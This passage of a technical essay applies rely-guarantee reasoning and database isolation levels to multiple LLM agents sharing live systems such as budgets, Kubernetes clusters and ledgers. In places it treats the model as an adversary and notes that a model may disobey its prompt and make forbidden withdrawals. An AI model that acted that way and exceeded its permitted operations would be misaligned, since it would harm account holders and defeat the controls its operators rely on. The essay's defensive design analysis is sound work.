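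Giving the two coding agents in the first section separate copies of the code would not have prevented the failure. Each copy would have worked, and Git would have merged them without a conflict because the agents changed different files. The merged program would still have failed on its first import. Separation logic lets us conclude "copy 1 works ∗ copy 2 works", but we can't infer from this whether the merged program works.

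Lyu and colleagues say that a language model reviewing merged code could in principle catch what Git misses, but typically fails because it has to reconstruct each agent's intentions from that code alone. Automatic merge rules exist for operations that give the same result in either order, such as two refunds, but order matters in most business logic. Many agents also work on systems that nobody can copy and merge, including production databases and live clusters.

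### Different files for different agents

When agents have to share one live system, a popular rule is that each may write only to its own objects. If Wᵢ is the set of objects that agent i may write, the rule gives each agent these conditions for every shared object x:

```
rely:        x ∈ Wᵢ  ⇒  x′ = x
guarantee:   x ∉ Wᵢ  ⇒  x′ = x
```

If the sets do not overlap, each agent's guarantee implies every other agent's rely condition, so the comparisons in the parallel rule succeed automatically. Vafeiadis and Parkinson give such conditions for a parallel quicksort in which two threads sort different ranges of one array. That program is correct because each thread also *reads* only its own range.

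The Kubernetes agents in the first section also followed the rule. The repair agent changed three existing services (`geo`, `profile` and `reservation`), and the canary agent only created the canary for `geo`, so every step satisfied both rely conditions. To see what was missing, let *Bad* be the set of services with the faulty image and L the repair agent's list of services. The repair agent's proof requires *Bad* ⊆ L, and the canary agent's proof requires the canary to have the same image as `geo`.

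| Time | Step | Bad ⊆ L | Canary matches `geo` |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | the repair agent lists the faulty services | true | no canary yet |
| 4.5 s | the canary agent reads the image of `geo` | true | no canary yet |
| 6.1 s | the canary agent creates the canary | **false** | true |
| 8.2 s | the repair agent fixes the three services | false | **false** |

Each agent made the other's assertion false by writing to its own object. Neither assertion is stable under the write-partition rule, which protects what an agent writes but not what it has read. Lyu and colleagues locate the bug in these unprotected reads.

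The repair agent's rely condition lacked the clause Bad′ ⊆ Bad, which means that no other writer adds a service with the faulty image. The canary agent's rely condition lacked a clause requiring the image of `geo` to stay the same. With either clause, comparing that agent's rely condition with the other's guarantee would have exposed the conflict before anyone ran the agents. The canary agent's guarantee lets it create a canary with any image, which could violate the first clause, and the repair agent's guarantee lets it change `geo`, which could violate the second.

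One of the two clauses is more useful than the other. The repair agent cannot guarantee that it will leave `geo` alone, because changing it is part of the task. But the canary agent could guarantee that it will never create a service with the faulty image, if its tool layer could identify that image. That guarantee alone would keep the faulty image off the cluster, because Bad ⊆ L would stay true and Bad would be empty once the repair agent had fixed everything on its list.

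Rereading `geo`'s image just before creating the canary would not have helped, because `geo` still had the faulty image at 6.1 seconds. Only the repair agent's list was out of date when an agent used it. The repair agent's closing check did include the canary, but the agent judged it to be outside the incident it had been asked to fix. Lyu and colleagues say that no stronger model would have acted differently. That seems doubtful given that check, although better judgement would not have helped if the canary had appeared a second later. Nothing else would have raised an alarm, because the canary ran no copies until the next release sent it traffic.

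A clause about the particular fact that the proof needs restricts other writers much less than extending the rule to forbid writes to anything another agent has read. The extended rule would rule out the canary failure, but agents search whole repositories and list whole clusters, so almost any write would break somebody's rely condition. The clause Bad′ ⊆ Bad lets other writers create, delete and reconfigure services freely, provided that no service starts to use the faulty image.

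## Database isolation levels as rely conditions

So far, a rely condition has held only if other writers kept to it or their tool layers restricted them. A database can enforce one itself, even when an accountant using the database doesn't know the condition exists. If she tries to change the balance while an agent is working, the database may hide the change from the agent, make her wait, or refuse the agent's write.

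A database transaction groups several reads and writes into one unit. It either commits, and all its writes take effect together, or aborts, and none do. Its isolation level determines which changes by other transactions it can read while it runs. *Alone Together* (Kaki, Nagar and colleagues, 2018) treats isolation levels as restrictions on the rely condition and builds a proof system on them.

### What each level allows

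Kaki and colleagues describe an isolation level by two conditions on what other transactions commit. *Run* covers changes between two steps of the transaction, and *Commit* covers the difference between the database the transaction last saw and the database when it commits. If a change violates either condition, the transaction cannot continue.

| Level | Changes that Run allows | Changes that Commit allows |
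|---|---|---|
| Read committed | any | any |
| Repeatable read (SQL standard) | any that leave the records already read as they were | any |
| Snapshot isolation | none | any that leave the records about to be overwritten as they were |
| Serializable | none | none |

Other transactions can still commit where the table lists "None". Under snapshot isolation, a transaction reads as if the database had been frozen when the transaction began (*Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, 2025), while others keep committing to the real one. The serializable row is simplified for proofs. A real database lets unrelated transactions commit while a serializable transaction runs, but the outcome is the same as if they had run before or after it.

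Repeatable read, as the standard defines it, protects existing records but allows new ones, called phantoms, to appear. The canary in the Kubernetes example was a phantom because it did not exist when the repair agent made its list.

The same isolation level name can mean different things in different databases. According to Kaki and colleagues, Microsoft's SQL Server implements repeatable read by locking each record that a transaction reads. MySQL gives the transaction a snapshot but does not check for conflicting writes at the end, and PostgreSQL's "repeatable read" is snapshot isolation. A proof should therefore use the two conditions for the specific database product.

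Few applications run at the strongest level. Mathiasen, Gondelman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Weak Isolation Levels in Separation Logic* that PostgreSQL, Oracle and SQL Server all default to read committed. Kaki and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of 18 databases in which only three were serializable by default and half did not offer serializability at all. They also cite a 2015 study of 67 open-source web applications, which found that weak isolation put 13% of the applications' invariants at risk.

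### The transaction rule

During a transaction, the rely condition R becomes R ∩ Run, which Kaki and colleagues call "R modulo" the isolation level. Under snapshot isolation, R ∩ Run contains only steps that change nothing, however permissive R is. The assertion r = b is therefore stable until the transaction is ready to commit, even if other writers may set the balance to anything. Under read committed, R ∩ Run equals R, so the isolation level adds no restriction beyond what the other writers already guarantee.

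The rule for a transaction with body c and database invariant I has these main premises:

- if c starts with I true and no writes of its own, it ends with Q true, by a proof that uses R ∩ Run as the rely condition;
- Q is stable under R ∩ Commit;
- whenever Q holds, applying all the transaction's writes in one step is in G;
- I is stable under both R and G.

The transaction then preserves I and guarantees G. Q relates the transaction's prepared writes to the database state, for example "the new balance will be r − a, and b is still r".

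A transaction's guarantee G describes only its commit, because its individual writes are invisible to everything else. A transaction can therefore empty a configuration record and refill it without breaking the guarantee that the configuration always parses. Doing the same to an ordinary file would break that guarantee.

The rule also requires a condition on the isolation level. Other transactions may commit several times between two steps of the transaction, but the stability checks consider one change at a time. This is sound only if a level that permits a series of changes also permits each change in it. Snapshot isolation would fail this condition if records were compared only by value, because it would permit a balance to go from 100 to 50 and back, which leaves it unchanged overall, but not permit the change to 50 alone. Kaki and colleagues prevent this by having every commit mark the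 records it writes with its own identifier, so a record never returns to exactly its earlier state.

A second rule lets a proof for one level carry over to any stronger level.

### Two orders with the same number

Kaki and colleagues' main example comes from TPC-C, a standard database benchmark that models a parts wholesaler. A `new_order` transaction reads the next order number from its district's record and increments the stored number. It then inserts an order, which includes a count of its order lines, and inserts one order line for each item. One of the benchmark's invariants requires each order's count to equal the number of order lines with that order's number.

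Suppose the next number is 2 and two customers order at the same time under read committed, one ordering two items and the other three.

| Step | Next number | Orders numbered 2 | Lines numbered 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first transaction reads 2 | 2 | none | 0 |
| The second transaction reads 2 | 2 | none | 0 |
| The second transaction finishes and commits | 3 | one, with count 3 | 3 |
| The first transaction finishes and commits | 4 | two, with counts 3 and 2 | 5 |

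Neither count matches the five lines. Both increments took effect, so the database lost no write. Kaki and colleagues note that the run shows none of the anomalies that researchers use to characterize read committed. A tool that searched for those anomalies would not detect the error.

A proof fails at the first read because the transaction then needs the assertion "my order number is the district's next number", and another `new_order` makes that false. Under snapshot isolation, Run keeps the assertion true while the transaction works. Commit keeps it true at the end because the transaction is about to overwrite the district's record, so no other transaction may have changed that record. Other transactions may still have added orders in other districts, but this does not affect the assertion.

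### Inferring the weakest sufficient level

Writing stable assertions for every statement of every transaction is tedious, so Kaki and colleagues built a tool, ACIDifier, that doesn't need them. A developer supplies the invariant and a guarantee for each transaction. ACIDifier works out how each transaction's code affects the database and uses an automatic theorem prover to check that the effect is stable, fits the guarantee and preserves the invariant. If a check fails, it tries the next stronger isolation level.

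When an effect depends on data that others may change, ACIDifier stabilizes it crudely. It discards the data's actual values and keeps only the fact that they came from some state satisfying the invariant. Nothing more could be kept if other writers were required only to preserve the invariant, which is the weakest of the five forms in the previous section. This is sometimes enough, as in an example where a transaction reads a balance and pays interest on it. ACIDifier discards the balance but keeps the fact that it was not negative, which proves that the interest is not negative either.

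For TPC-C, Kaki and colleagues checked four of the benchmark's twelve invariants. ACIDifier took less than a minute on a laptop and found these levels:

| Database | New order | Delivery | Payment | Order status | Stock level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MySQL | serializable | serializable | read committed | read committed | read committed |
| PostgreSQL | snapshot | snapshot | read committed | read committed | read committed |

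MySQL needs the stronger setting because its snapshot level does not check for conflicting writes.

As a test, Kaki and colleagues ran a demanding workload under all 243 ways of assigning three levels to five transactions. At least one invariant failed in 171 of them, but never under the levels that ACIDifier had chosen. (They do not break the count down by database. On PostgreSQL, strengthening the inferred levels gives 108 assignments that should be safe, which leaves at most 135 to fail, so the 171 presumably include failures on MySQL.)

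Snapshot isolation was not enough for their other application, a course registration system. One transaction enrols a student in a course, and another deletes a student who has no enrolments. If they run concurrently, the first can insert an enrolment while the second deletes the student, leaving an enrolment for a student who no longer exists. The transactions write different records, so the Commit condition of snapshot isolation allows both to commit. ACIDifier made both transactions serializable.

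Kaki and colleagues do not discuss language models, but their transactions take arguments, such as a customer and a list of items, and the proofs hold for all values of those arguments. A tool layer could offer the model a fixed set of these transactions and let it choose the arguments. The existing proofs would then cover any arguments the model chose. They would not cover an agent that writes its own SQL. They also would not cover one long transaction in which the agent reads back what it has just written, because the inference assumes that a transaction never reads or overwrites its own writes.

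All of this also assumes that the database provides the isolation level it claims. Mathiasen, Gondelman and colleagues note that testers have found numerous isolation bugs in commercial databases. They specified three weak isolation levels in separation logic and proved that a small key-value store they wrote for the purpose meets the snapshot isolation specification. *Verifying Isolation Levels of Database Implementations for Free Using Separation Logic* (Mathiasen, Timany and Birkedal, 2026) then proved that any database meeting one of these specifications provides the corresponding level as database theory defines it, whatever its clients do. The method applies only to databases written in a research language, which excludes PostgreSQL and MySQL. Their isolation levels must still be assumed, because tests can reveal violations but cannot prove there are none.

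### A model call inside a transaction

The simplest way to protect the budget program is to put all of it, including the model call, into one transaction:

```
begin
    r := b
    a := model(r)
    if a ≤ r then b := b − a
commit
```

Under snapshot isolation, the transaction rule succeeds where the earlier proof of two spending scaffolds failed. Let R and G both be Down, the condition that the balance may fall but never below 0. While the transaction runs, the balance it sees cannot change, so r = b survives the model call. If the program is about to write a new balance, Commit requires that nobody has changed the old one, so the new balance is r − a, which is at least 0. The guarantee is contained in the rely condition, so any number of copies can run together. (This is the shortcut that treated the whole program as one atomic step. It was unsound before, but here the database makes the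 runs that commit behave as if it were true.)

The second agent still spends 50 during the first agent's model call, as in the run that ended at −20. The first agent's model then returns 70, but the database detects that the balance has changed and aborts the first agent's transaction, so the balance stays at 50. The proof does not establish that the first agent ever completes a payment.

Under read committed, the default isolation level in PostgreSQL, Oracle and SQL Server, the same program reaches −20 as before. Wrapping an agent's work in `begin` and `commit` at that level therefore does not help this proof.

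The other drawback is that the transaction stays open for as long as the model takes. Lyu and colleagues describe how this affects two classical methods of keeping transactions serializable. If the database locks what a transaction reads, other agents wait for minutes, and deadlocks become routine. If it checks for conflicts at the end instead, a failed check discards all the model's work. Agents make both problems worse because they read so widely.

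Snapshot isolation avoids much of this because its final check covers only the records being written, but it therefore does not protect everything else the agent has read. If the Kubernetes cluster had been a database with snapshot isolation, the repair agent would have overwritten three services and the canary agent would have added a fourth. Both would have committed because their writes do not overlap, and the canary would still have had the faulty image. Serializable isolation would have prevented that result, because running the two agents one after the other, in either order, does not produce it.

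Khan found that an agent that writes nothing automatically passes validation in his snapshot-isolation runtime, because the runtime checks an agent's reads only if the agent also writes. A reviewing agent can read an old version of a document and report on it to a second agent, which then acts on the report. The database doesn't track the link between the old read and the second agent's action. Khan points out that databases have the same gap for read-only transactions, but it matters more when an agent's main output is advice to other agents.

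The isolation level also covers only data in the database. A purchasing agent's prompt might contain a stock count from a table, a supplier's certificate from a web service and a manager's approval from another source, and the certificate can expire during the model call without causing a database conflict. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a prototype for this situation. Its proxies record what the agent reads from the database and outside services, along with the policy rules and approvals it depends on. A separate admission check then decides whether the write may go ahead, so the database can run at read committed.

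### A model call between two transactions

If each tool call opens and closes its own transaction, the model call falls between two of them:

```
transaction:   r := b
a := model(r)
transaction:   if a ≤ r then b := b − a
```

Even the serializable level cannot prevent the overdraft here. The first transaction reads a balance of 100, the second agent's transaction spends 50, and the last transaction subtracts 70, which leaves −20. The three transactions ran one after another, so the execution satisfies the serializable guarantee.

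In a proof, Run applies only while a transaction is open. Between the two transactions, other writers can take any step in R, so only the ceiling of r = b still holds, as in the rule for model calls. If other writers only add money, that ceiling is r ≤ b, and the program is correct at any isolation level. If they may also spend, the ceiling is too weak to be useful.

The last transaction can instead read the balance again and test a ≤ b. This repair failed earlier because another writer could act between the test and the subtraction. A transaction at the snapshot level or above closes that gap and lasts milliseconds. At read committed, the gap remains. Kaki and colleagues describe the same failure in the course registration system, where two enrolments both read that one place is free, both subtract one, and leave the course with −1 places.

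For two spending scaffolds with the same balance, the possibilities are:

| Arrangement | Read committed | Snapshot | Serializable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call inside one transaction | can overspend | safe | safe |
| Model call between two, with the test against the old copy | can overspend | can overspend | can overspend |
| Model call between two, with the test against the current balance | can overspend | safe | safe |

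The third arrangement gives the same safety as the first without holding a transaction open during the model call. It works because the payment depends on the database only through one short test, a ≤ b. A code change that depends on forty files has no such test, so the scaffold would have to compare all forty with the versions in the prompt.

### Replicas and caches

All the rules so far assume one current state. Kaki and colleagues make this assumption explicit, and distinguish weak isolation, where transactions interfere on one database, from weak consistency, where copies of the data disagree. Many systems keep replicas on several machines, and updates take time to spread. A cache is also a copy that may be out of date. The balance may then be 50 on one machine and 100 on another, so b ≤ 50 is true on the first and false on the second.

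The same problem arises inside a single computer, because processor cores do not all see writes to memory at the same time. Lahav, Dongol and Wehrheim adapt the method to this case in *Rely-Guarantee Reasoning for Causally Consistent Shared Memory*. Under causal consistency, threads may see unrelated writes in different orders, but if one write depends on another, every thread sees the two in the right order.

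In their first example, x and y start at 0. One thread sets x to 1 and then y to 1, while a second thread reads y and then x. For agents, x = 1 might mean that a report is complete, and y = 1 that a "ready" flag is up. With one current state, a second thread that starts after the first has finished must read 1 both times. Under causal consistency, it has a sequence of states it may see:

```
(x = 0, y = 0),   then (x = 1, y = 0),   then (x = 1, y = 1)
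```

The reading agent may stay at an early state for a while or skip ahead, but it cannot go back. So if it sees the flag, it will also see the complete report. If it does not see the flag, it cannot tell whether the report is complete, because the report may have been ready for some time.

Lahav and colleagues change the proof system in two ways. Assertions describe the sequence of states that a particular thread may see, such as "first states in which y is not 1, then states in which x is 1", and they must be stable under the memory's internal steps as well as the steps of other threads. For a replicated balance, the rely condition therefore has to include replicas catching up, because a replica's balance can change from 100 to 50 long after the payment, when no writer is active.

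Checking immediately before payment is therefore not enough if the check reads a lagging copy. Two agents using different replicas can both test a ≤ b against 100, pay immediately, and still overspend. In Lahav and colleagues' model, an ordinary read may return an old value, but an instruction that reads and writes in one atomic step must read the newest. Their proof of a classic mutual-exclusion algorithm depends on this and uses such an instruction for every access to one of the shared variables. Similarly, a scaffold can fill its prompt from a nearby replica if the final check and the payment go through the single machine that determines the order of payments.

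Some facts remain true even when a read is stale. If other writers only add money and an old balance already reflects the scaffold's own payments, that balance is at most the newest one, so r ≤ b still holds. Causal consistency ensures that the balance reflects those payments, because a thread always sees its own writes, but a simple cache may not. A scaffold that makes a payment and then reads an older balance from a cache can overspend without interference from other writers, just as the earlier loop would if it did not reduce its allowance.

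When an agent's data come from several providers, there may be no single moment that a snapshot could represent. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (2026) notes that providers may not share a clock, and that versions available at the same time can be incompatible. For example, a document search index works only with the embedding model (the program that converts text to numbers for searching) that built it. Fixing both versions while the agent works keeps them stable, but searches still fail if a different model built the index. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* therefore treats stability and compatibility as separate guarantees, and defines its snapshot level by a set of compatible versions instead of by a time. In a rely-guarantee proof, "this model built this index" would be a separate assertion, which the scaffold has to establish when it chooses the versions.

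## Proving that a writer satisfies the rely condition

A scaffold's proof assumes R, so somebody has to show that the other writers keep to it. For each such writer W, the obligation is

```
for every step (s, s′) that W can take:   (s, s′) ∈ R
```

As with the parallel rule, one proves that all of W's steps lie in some guarantee G, then checks that G ⊆ R. Zhao's *Mechanising Local Rely-Guarantee Reasoning over the seL4 Trace Monad* formalizes both parts for programs that run on seL4, a verified operating-system kernel.

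Proving that G is included in R is usually the easier part, because both are short formulas. Finding a G that W satisfies is harder, and no method works for every program.

### Why no test works for every program

Suppose a tool could decide, for any program, whether all its steps satisfy b ≤ b′. Take any program P that does not touch the balance *b*, and put a withdrawal after it:

```
P;  b := b − 1
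```

This program lowers the balance if and only if P finishes. The tool would therefore be able to decide whether an arbitrary program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. In a simple case, x := 0 follows Amadio's endless loop. The program still satisfies the guarantee that nothing changes, because execution never reaches the assignment.

A tool can still decide many particular cases, or check runs up to a fixed length, as Metere notes. But an agent with an unrestricted command line can write and run any program, so deciding what it may do to the balance is at least as hard as deciding this for all programs.

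### One check per operation

A tool layer with a fixed set of operations avoids this difficulty. We stop asking whether a run ever reaches a particular write and assume that it can. Suppose each operation runs in one atomic step. It tests its arguments x and the current state s, and if the test T succeeds, it changes the state to e(x, s). The check for that operation is

```
for all s and x:   T(x, s)  implies  (s, e(x, s)) ∈ R
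```

Here are the results for some operations on the balance under the two rely conditions from the earlier examples. Under Up, other writers can only raise the balance, and under Down, they can only lower it, but not below 0.

| Operation | New balance | Within Up? | Within Down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| read the balance | b | yes | yes |
| credit d, if d ≥ 0 | b + d | yes | no |
| credit d, for any d | b + d | no, if d = −30 | no, if d = 30 |
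| spend a, if 0 ≤ a ≤ b | b − a | no | yes |
| set the balance to v, for any v | v | no | no |

An agent that can use only the first two operations satisfies Up, regardless of the order in which it uses them or how long it runs. Each new tool requires one more check. As the third row shows, a small test can matter a lot, because a refund tool that accepts negative amounts can also be used to spend.

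A solver can do these checks automatically. For the second row, it searches for numbers with d ≥ 0 and b > b + d and finds none. For the third row, it finds a counterexample. The search always finishes for linear integer arithmetic, but no general method exists once the formulas multiply unknown integers. An operation such as "run this script" raises the original problem again. If an operation takes several atomic steps, each step needs its own check.

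The method can reject a writer that never violates the rely condition. Suppose an operation sets the balance of a closed account to 0. If closed accounts are always empty, the operation never lowers a balance. But the check also covers states where a closed account holds 50, and it fails because the operation would lower that balance. The usual fix is to add the invariant "closed accounts are empty", assume it before each operation, and prove that every writer preserves it.

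For agents, assuming that every operation can happen loses very little precision. If the model may return anything, it may request any available operation on its next turn.

### Prompts and permissions

A prompt adds nothing to an agent's guarantee, for the same reason it adds nothing to R. A refund agent with the tools `credit` and `spend` can spend 50 even if its prompt forbids spending. Bringing the agent within Up requires removing `spend` from its tool layer.

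A good model may disobey such a prompt very rarely, but a relation cannot express how often a step occurs. If a model disobeyed once in 100,000 calls, a system that made a million calls would make ten forbidden withdrawals on average. After any one of them, the judgement would not cover the rest of that run.

Where a restriction is enforced also determines which writers it covers. A check in the tool layer limits only the agents that use that layer, while a database permission limits every program with the same login, including a scaffold with a bug in its checks. For example, if a login can insert rows into a ledger but not change or delete them, programs using that login can only make the ledger grow.

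Zhao's setting, Microkit, takes this approach further. Microkit is a toolkit for building systems on seL4, and the developer fixes the components, their memory regions and the channels between them at build time. A component cannot write to memory outside its regions, so part of its guarantee holds whatever its code does. The fixed list of components also identifies every other writer. Agents, however, often start sub-agents while they run, so a tool layer has to repeat the inclusion checks each time one starts.

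### Verification of agent skills

The nearest published work on agents concerns *skills*, packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In Metere's system, each skill has a manifest that declares its *capabilities*, such as reading files or sending data over the network. The goal is to prove that the skill uses no others. Since the model counts as an adversary, the proof comes from two restrictions around it:

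- a static analysis reads the skill's scripts and computes a set that includes every effect they could have;
- a typed dispatch function, through which every tool call must pass, accepts only calls whose capability is in the manifest.

The proof needs both the dispatch function and the analysis of the scripts. The dispatch function receives the model's request to run a script but can't observe what the script does afterwards, and the analysis doesn't cover actions that the model requests directly. If a script builds and runs new code, the analysis assumes that the script could do anything.

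In Metere's worked example, a skill fetches web pages from one domain and summarizes them. The analysis showed that the skill's script also wrote to a cache directory not listed in the manifest, so the operator had to declare the write or change the script. In a rely-guarantee proof, an undeclared write like this would make another agent's R too narrow.

However, the formal definition requires every capability in the record of a run to be declared, including those in refused requests, so an adversarial model can violate it by requesting an undeclared one. Metere's argument does support the weaker claim that no undeclared call is executed. This is all a guarantee needs, because a refused request changes no data.

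Capabilities are also coarser than guarantees. A declared right to write in `./.cache/` implies that the skill leaves other files alone, but not that it only appends to a log or only raises a balance. To guarantee those limits, the tool layer must also restrict the effect of each write, as `credit` does.

Some of the implementation is weaker than the theory. By default, it scans scripts with text patterns instead of a full program analyser, so it could miss a write made through a renamed function. Metere's proofs are sketches, and they assume that the runtime is correct. Metere considers Cedar, an Amazon system for deciding whether to allow a request, stronger here because its evaluator is formally verified.

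A third method searches for sequences of calls in which the world changes without a matching entry in the audit log. By default, it tries every sequence. Ten capabilities and eight calls give 11⁸ (about 214 million) sequences, so searching up to the worked example's limit of 100 calls is infeasible without a solver. The inclusion check needs no limit on the number of calls because it covers one step at a time.

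Metere's method has no rely condition. If another writer changes a file after a call is approved but before it runs, the system can at best detect the discrepancy afterwards from the log. The method therefore helps to show that an agent's writes are safe for other writers, but their writes may still make the agent's own results wrong.

### Assuming that the model meets its specification

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, make a nearly opposite assumption, that if the precondition of a model step holds, the model *can* produce a result that satisfies the step's postcondition. They describe a workflow as a graph of steps with preconditions and postconditions, and use the proof assistant Lean to check that the steps fit together. The check finds mistakes such as a step that reads a data field no earlier step produces.

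The check seems useful for a different purpose, which is identifying poor designs before anyone runs them. For five models on 50 hard coding problems, workflows that passed the check solved 58.3% on average, compared with 43.5% for those that failed it. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. However, the comparison used only three passing and three failing workflows for each set of tasks, and the better workflows also tended to have better retry loops.

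The statement "The model can produce a refund" cannot supply a guarantee, because a guarantee must cover every step the agent might take and the statement is compatible with the model sometimes producing a withdrawal. Changing "can" to "will" would make the agent's good behaviour an assumption of the proof. Wang and colleagues check this assumption afterwards on individual runs, using Lean, ordinary Python tests and, for conditions stated only in natural language, another language model as judge. Even a perfect judge would find a forbidden write only after another agent's proof had stopped applying.

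A team can combine the two kinds of assumption. It could prove from the tool layer alone that the agent never lowers the balance, and use a Lean4Agent-style check to make it more likely that the refunds go to the right people.

### Deriving the conditions from code

When the code of every writer is available, a program can work out the rely and guarantee conditions. *Generating Rely-Guarantee Conditions with the Conditional-Writes Domain*, by James Tobler and Graeme Smith (2026), does this with one simple form of condition. For each variable *v*, the analysis records a *write-condition*, which describes the states in which a thread may write to *v*, and ignores the value written. The resulting relation allows a step to change *v* only if the state before the step satisfies *v*'s write-condition.

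One example has two threads, T₀ and T₁, and three variables, *r*, *x* and *z*. T₀ sets *r* to 0. If z = 0, it also sets *x* to 0 and then, in effect, copies *x* into *r*. T₁ sets *x* to 1 if z = 1. The claim that *r* is 0 at the end would fail if T₁ could change *x* just before T₀ copied it.

| Round | Thread | Changes by the other thread that the analysis allows for | Write-conditions found |
|---|---|---|---|
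| 1 | T₀ | none yet | *r* in any state; *x* if r = 0 and z = 0; *z* never |
| 2 | T₁ | *r* in any state; *x* if z = 0; *z* never | *x* if z = 1; *r* and *z* never |
| 3 | T₀ | *x* if z = 1; *r* and *z* never | the same as in round 1 |

In the first round, the analysis computes the states that T₀ can reach alone and derives T₀'s guarantee from the assertion before each assignment. To turn this guarantee into T₁'s rely condition, the analysis drops r = 0 from the write-condition of *x*, because T₀ can change *r* to 0 and then write *x*. Over two steps, *x* can therefore change even if *r* was not 0 at the start.

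In the second round, the analysis computes T₁'s reachable states and stabilizes each assertion under that rely condition. T₁ writes *x* only when z = 1, which gives its guarantee. The analysis then returns to T₀. While T₀ is in its branch, z = 0 and no other thread can change *z*, so T₁ cannot write *x*. All of T₀'s assertions are already stable and its guarantee is unchanged. The analysis can stop because it has reached a *fixpoint*, a result that another round would not change.

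Tobler and Smith tested a Python prototype on only five short programs, chosen because this form of condition is enough to verify them. The prototype verified two when it tracked a single constant value for each variable, and all five when it tracked sets of alternatives, each in about 12 milliseconds or less. Making every rely condition transitive in advance was usually slower than stabilizing each assertion repeatedly, and it left one of the five programs unverified. The prototype's input language has no procedure calls, locks or threads created during a run, so the prototype could not analyze a real scaffold.

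One could give the analysis a stand-in for an agent instead: a loop that repeatedly picks any tool and any arguments. This is the arbitrary return value written as a program, and its guarantee covers whatever the model might do. Suppose the tools can edit a configuration file only if a change ticket has approval, and no tool can approve tickets. The analysis should find that the file is stable while the ticket lacks approval. (A manager can approve the ticket, of course, and the analysis has no code for the manager.)

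Write-conditions would not help the budget scaffold. A refund script may write to the balance in any state, so the analysis would record that the balance can change at any time, but not that it can only rise. Tobler and Smith cite earlier analyses by Monat and Miné that record numerical constraints between old and new values, and b ≤ b′ is a constraint of that kind.

Le, Sanán and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Multi-threaded Programs by Inference of Rely-Guarantee Specifications*, use counterexamples to repair sequential proofs. In their example, *x* starts at 0, one thread adds 1 to it while *x* < 10, and another sets it to 20. The tool first proves each thread correct alone. A solver then finds assertions that the other thread can break, such as *x* = 0, and the tool adds the missing states and tries again. In the fourth round the proofs are consistent, and they show that *x*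 ends at 20 or 21. The tool records transitions as pairs of conditions on the states before and after. No finite list of such pairs can express b ≤ b′ over an unlimited range of balances, so this tool would not find Up either.

### Handles that carry their own conditions

So far each writer has had one guarantee for everything it can reach. Gordon, Ernst and Grossman (2013), in *Rely-Guarantee References for Refinement Types Over Aliased Mutable Data*, attach the conditions to each reference to a piece of data. They write the type of a reference as

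```
ref{T | P}[R, G]
```

T is the type of the data, and P is an assertion about the data. G limits what a program may do through this reference, and R limits what it may do through any other reference to the same data. P must be stable under R. Two references to the same data may coexist only if each one's G implies the other's R.

A counter that can only rise has the type `ref{nat | any}[increasing, increasing]`, where "any" means P imposes no restriction. A second reference to it can be read-only, with the same R and a G that permits no change.

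The type checker compares the rely and guarantee conditions whenever a program copies a reference. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a reference whose holder may increase a number but assumes that others will only decrease it. A second reference of that type would break the first one's rely condition, because its holder could also increase the number. The program can still replace the original with two references that allow increases, provided that neither holder assumes anything about how the other will change the number.

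File handles for agents could work in the same way, although none of these papers proposes it. A tool layer would issue handles such as these:

| Handle for a log | Others may (R) | The holder may (G) | Can the holder share an identical copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| append | only append | only append | yes |
| read | only append | change nothing | yes |
| exclusive edit | change nothing | make any change | no |

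An agent with an append handle could pass a copy to a sub-agent without affecting anyone's proof, but an agent with the exclusive handle would have to give it up or exchange it for weaker ones. Similarly, a budget scaffold could not pass its spending rights to a sub-agent, because the parent relies on nobody else spending.

Handles suit agents because the code that holds one can remain unverified. *Verifying Invariants of Lock-Free Data Structures with Rely-Guarantee and Refinement Types* (Gordon, Ernst and colleagues, 2017) emphasizes this benefit. If unverified code tries to write through a restricted reference in a way that G forbids, the program fails the type check. The paper also describes a stack with separate references for adding and removing items. If every outside reference can only remove items, a loop that empties the stack must finish. Similarly, if every outside handle could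 close support tickets but not open them, an agent working through the queue would be sure to finish.

The 2017 paper also corrects an error in the 2013 design, which was unsound for concurrent programs because it treated an expression such as "the current value plus 1" as if nobody could write between the read and the assignment. The 2017 version makes each read and write a separate step. It also has an atomic operation that stores the new value only if the old one is still there, so the proof that the write obeys G can assume the old value was in place just before the write.

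These types prove less than a full rely-guarantee specification. They show that a counter never falls but not that it rose by the right amount. They also depend on the programming language to prevent forged references. Because a file system is a public namespace, a tool layer that uses handles would have to reject bare paths.

### Writers without a proof

None of these methods covers an accountant with a database console, because a person has no code to analyse. An external service that posts directly to the ledger has code, but its owner rarely shows it to customers. The service's documentation may describe its current behaviour without limiting how it behaves after the next update.

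A proof can still include these writers as assumptions. In Zhao's version of the parallel rule, the rely condition for a combined system is R₁ ∩ R₂, so outside writers must satisfy the rely condition of every component at once. If the budget scaffold needs a balance that never falls, and another agent needs one that never exceeds 1,000, the accountant has to respect both. For the scaffold and the refund script, the final claim would be something like this:

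> If the accounts staff and the payment provider only raise the balance, and the database and tool layer work as specified, then the balance never falls below 0.

The first condition is false if the payment provider can take money back after a disputed payment.

A team can check an assumption like this against the ledger's history. One withdrawal by the provider in the past year refutes it, but a year without one doesn't prove it, and is weaker evidence if disputes are rare.

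Reducing what the proof assumes may be better. The accountant could use a form that offers only `credit`, with a login that cannot change the balance in any other way. She then satisfies Up for the same reason as the refund agent, and the remaining assumption concerns the few administrators who can change permissions. The payment provider could post its reversals to a separate account, which a tool with known operations would settle later. Where neither change is possible, the scaffold has to check the balance when it writes.

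## Locks and version checks before a write

If the accountant keeps her database console, the scaffold cannot rely on the balance it read before the model call. It can still test the balance at the moment it pays. A validated write does this in one atomic step, which checks a condition on the current state and makes the change only if the condition holds:

```
r := b
a := model(r)
atomically:   if 0 ≤ a ≤ b then b := b − a
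```

The test and the subtraction are now a single step, so no other writer can act between them. In a database, one conditional update statement is enough, as long as the database tests the condition and changes the row in a single step.

### The budget proof

The proof needs only b ≥ 0 and never relates *b* to the snapshot. Reading the balance and calling the model do not change *b*. For the last line, b ≥ 0 before the step gives b ≥ 0 after it, since b − a ≥ 0 whenever a ≤ b. The rule for basic commands also requires b ≥ 0 to be stable, so no other writer may turn a non-negative balance into a negative one. *Any* again means that others may do anything to *b* but leave *r* and *a* alone, and *Down* that the balance stays the same or falls to no less than 0. Two judgements hold:

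```
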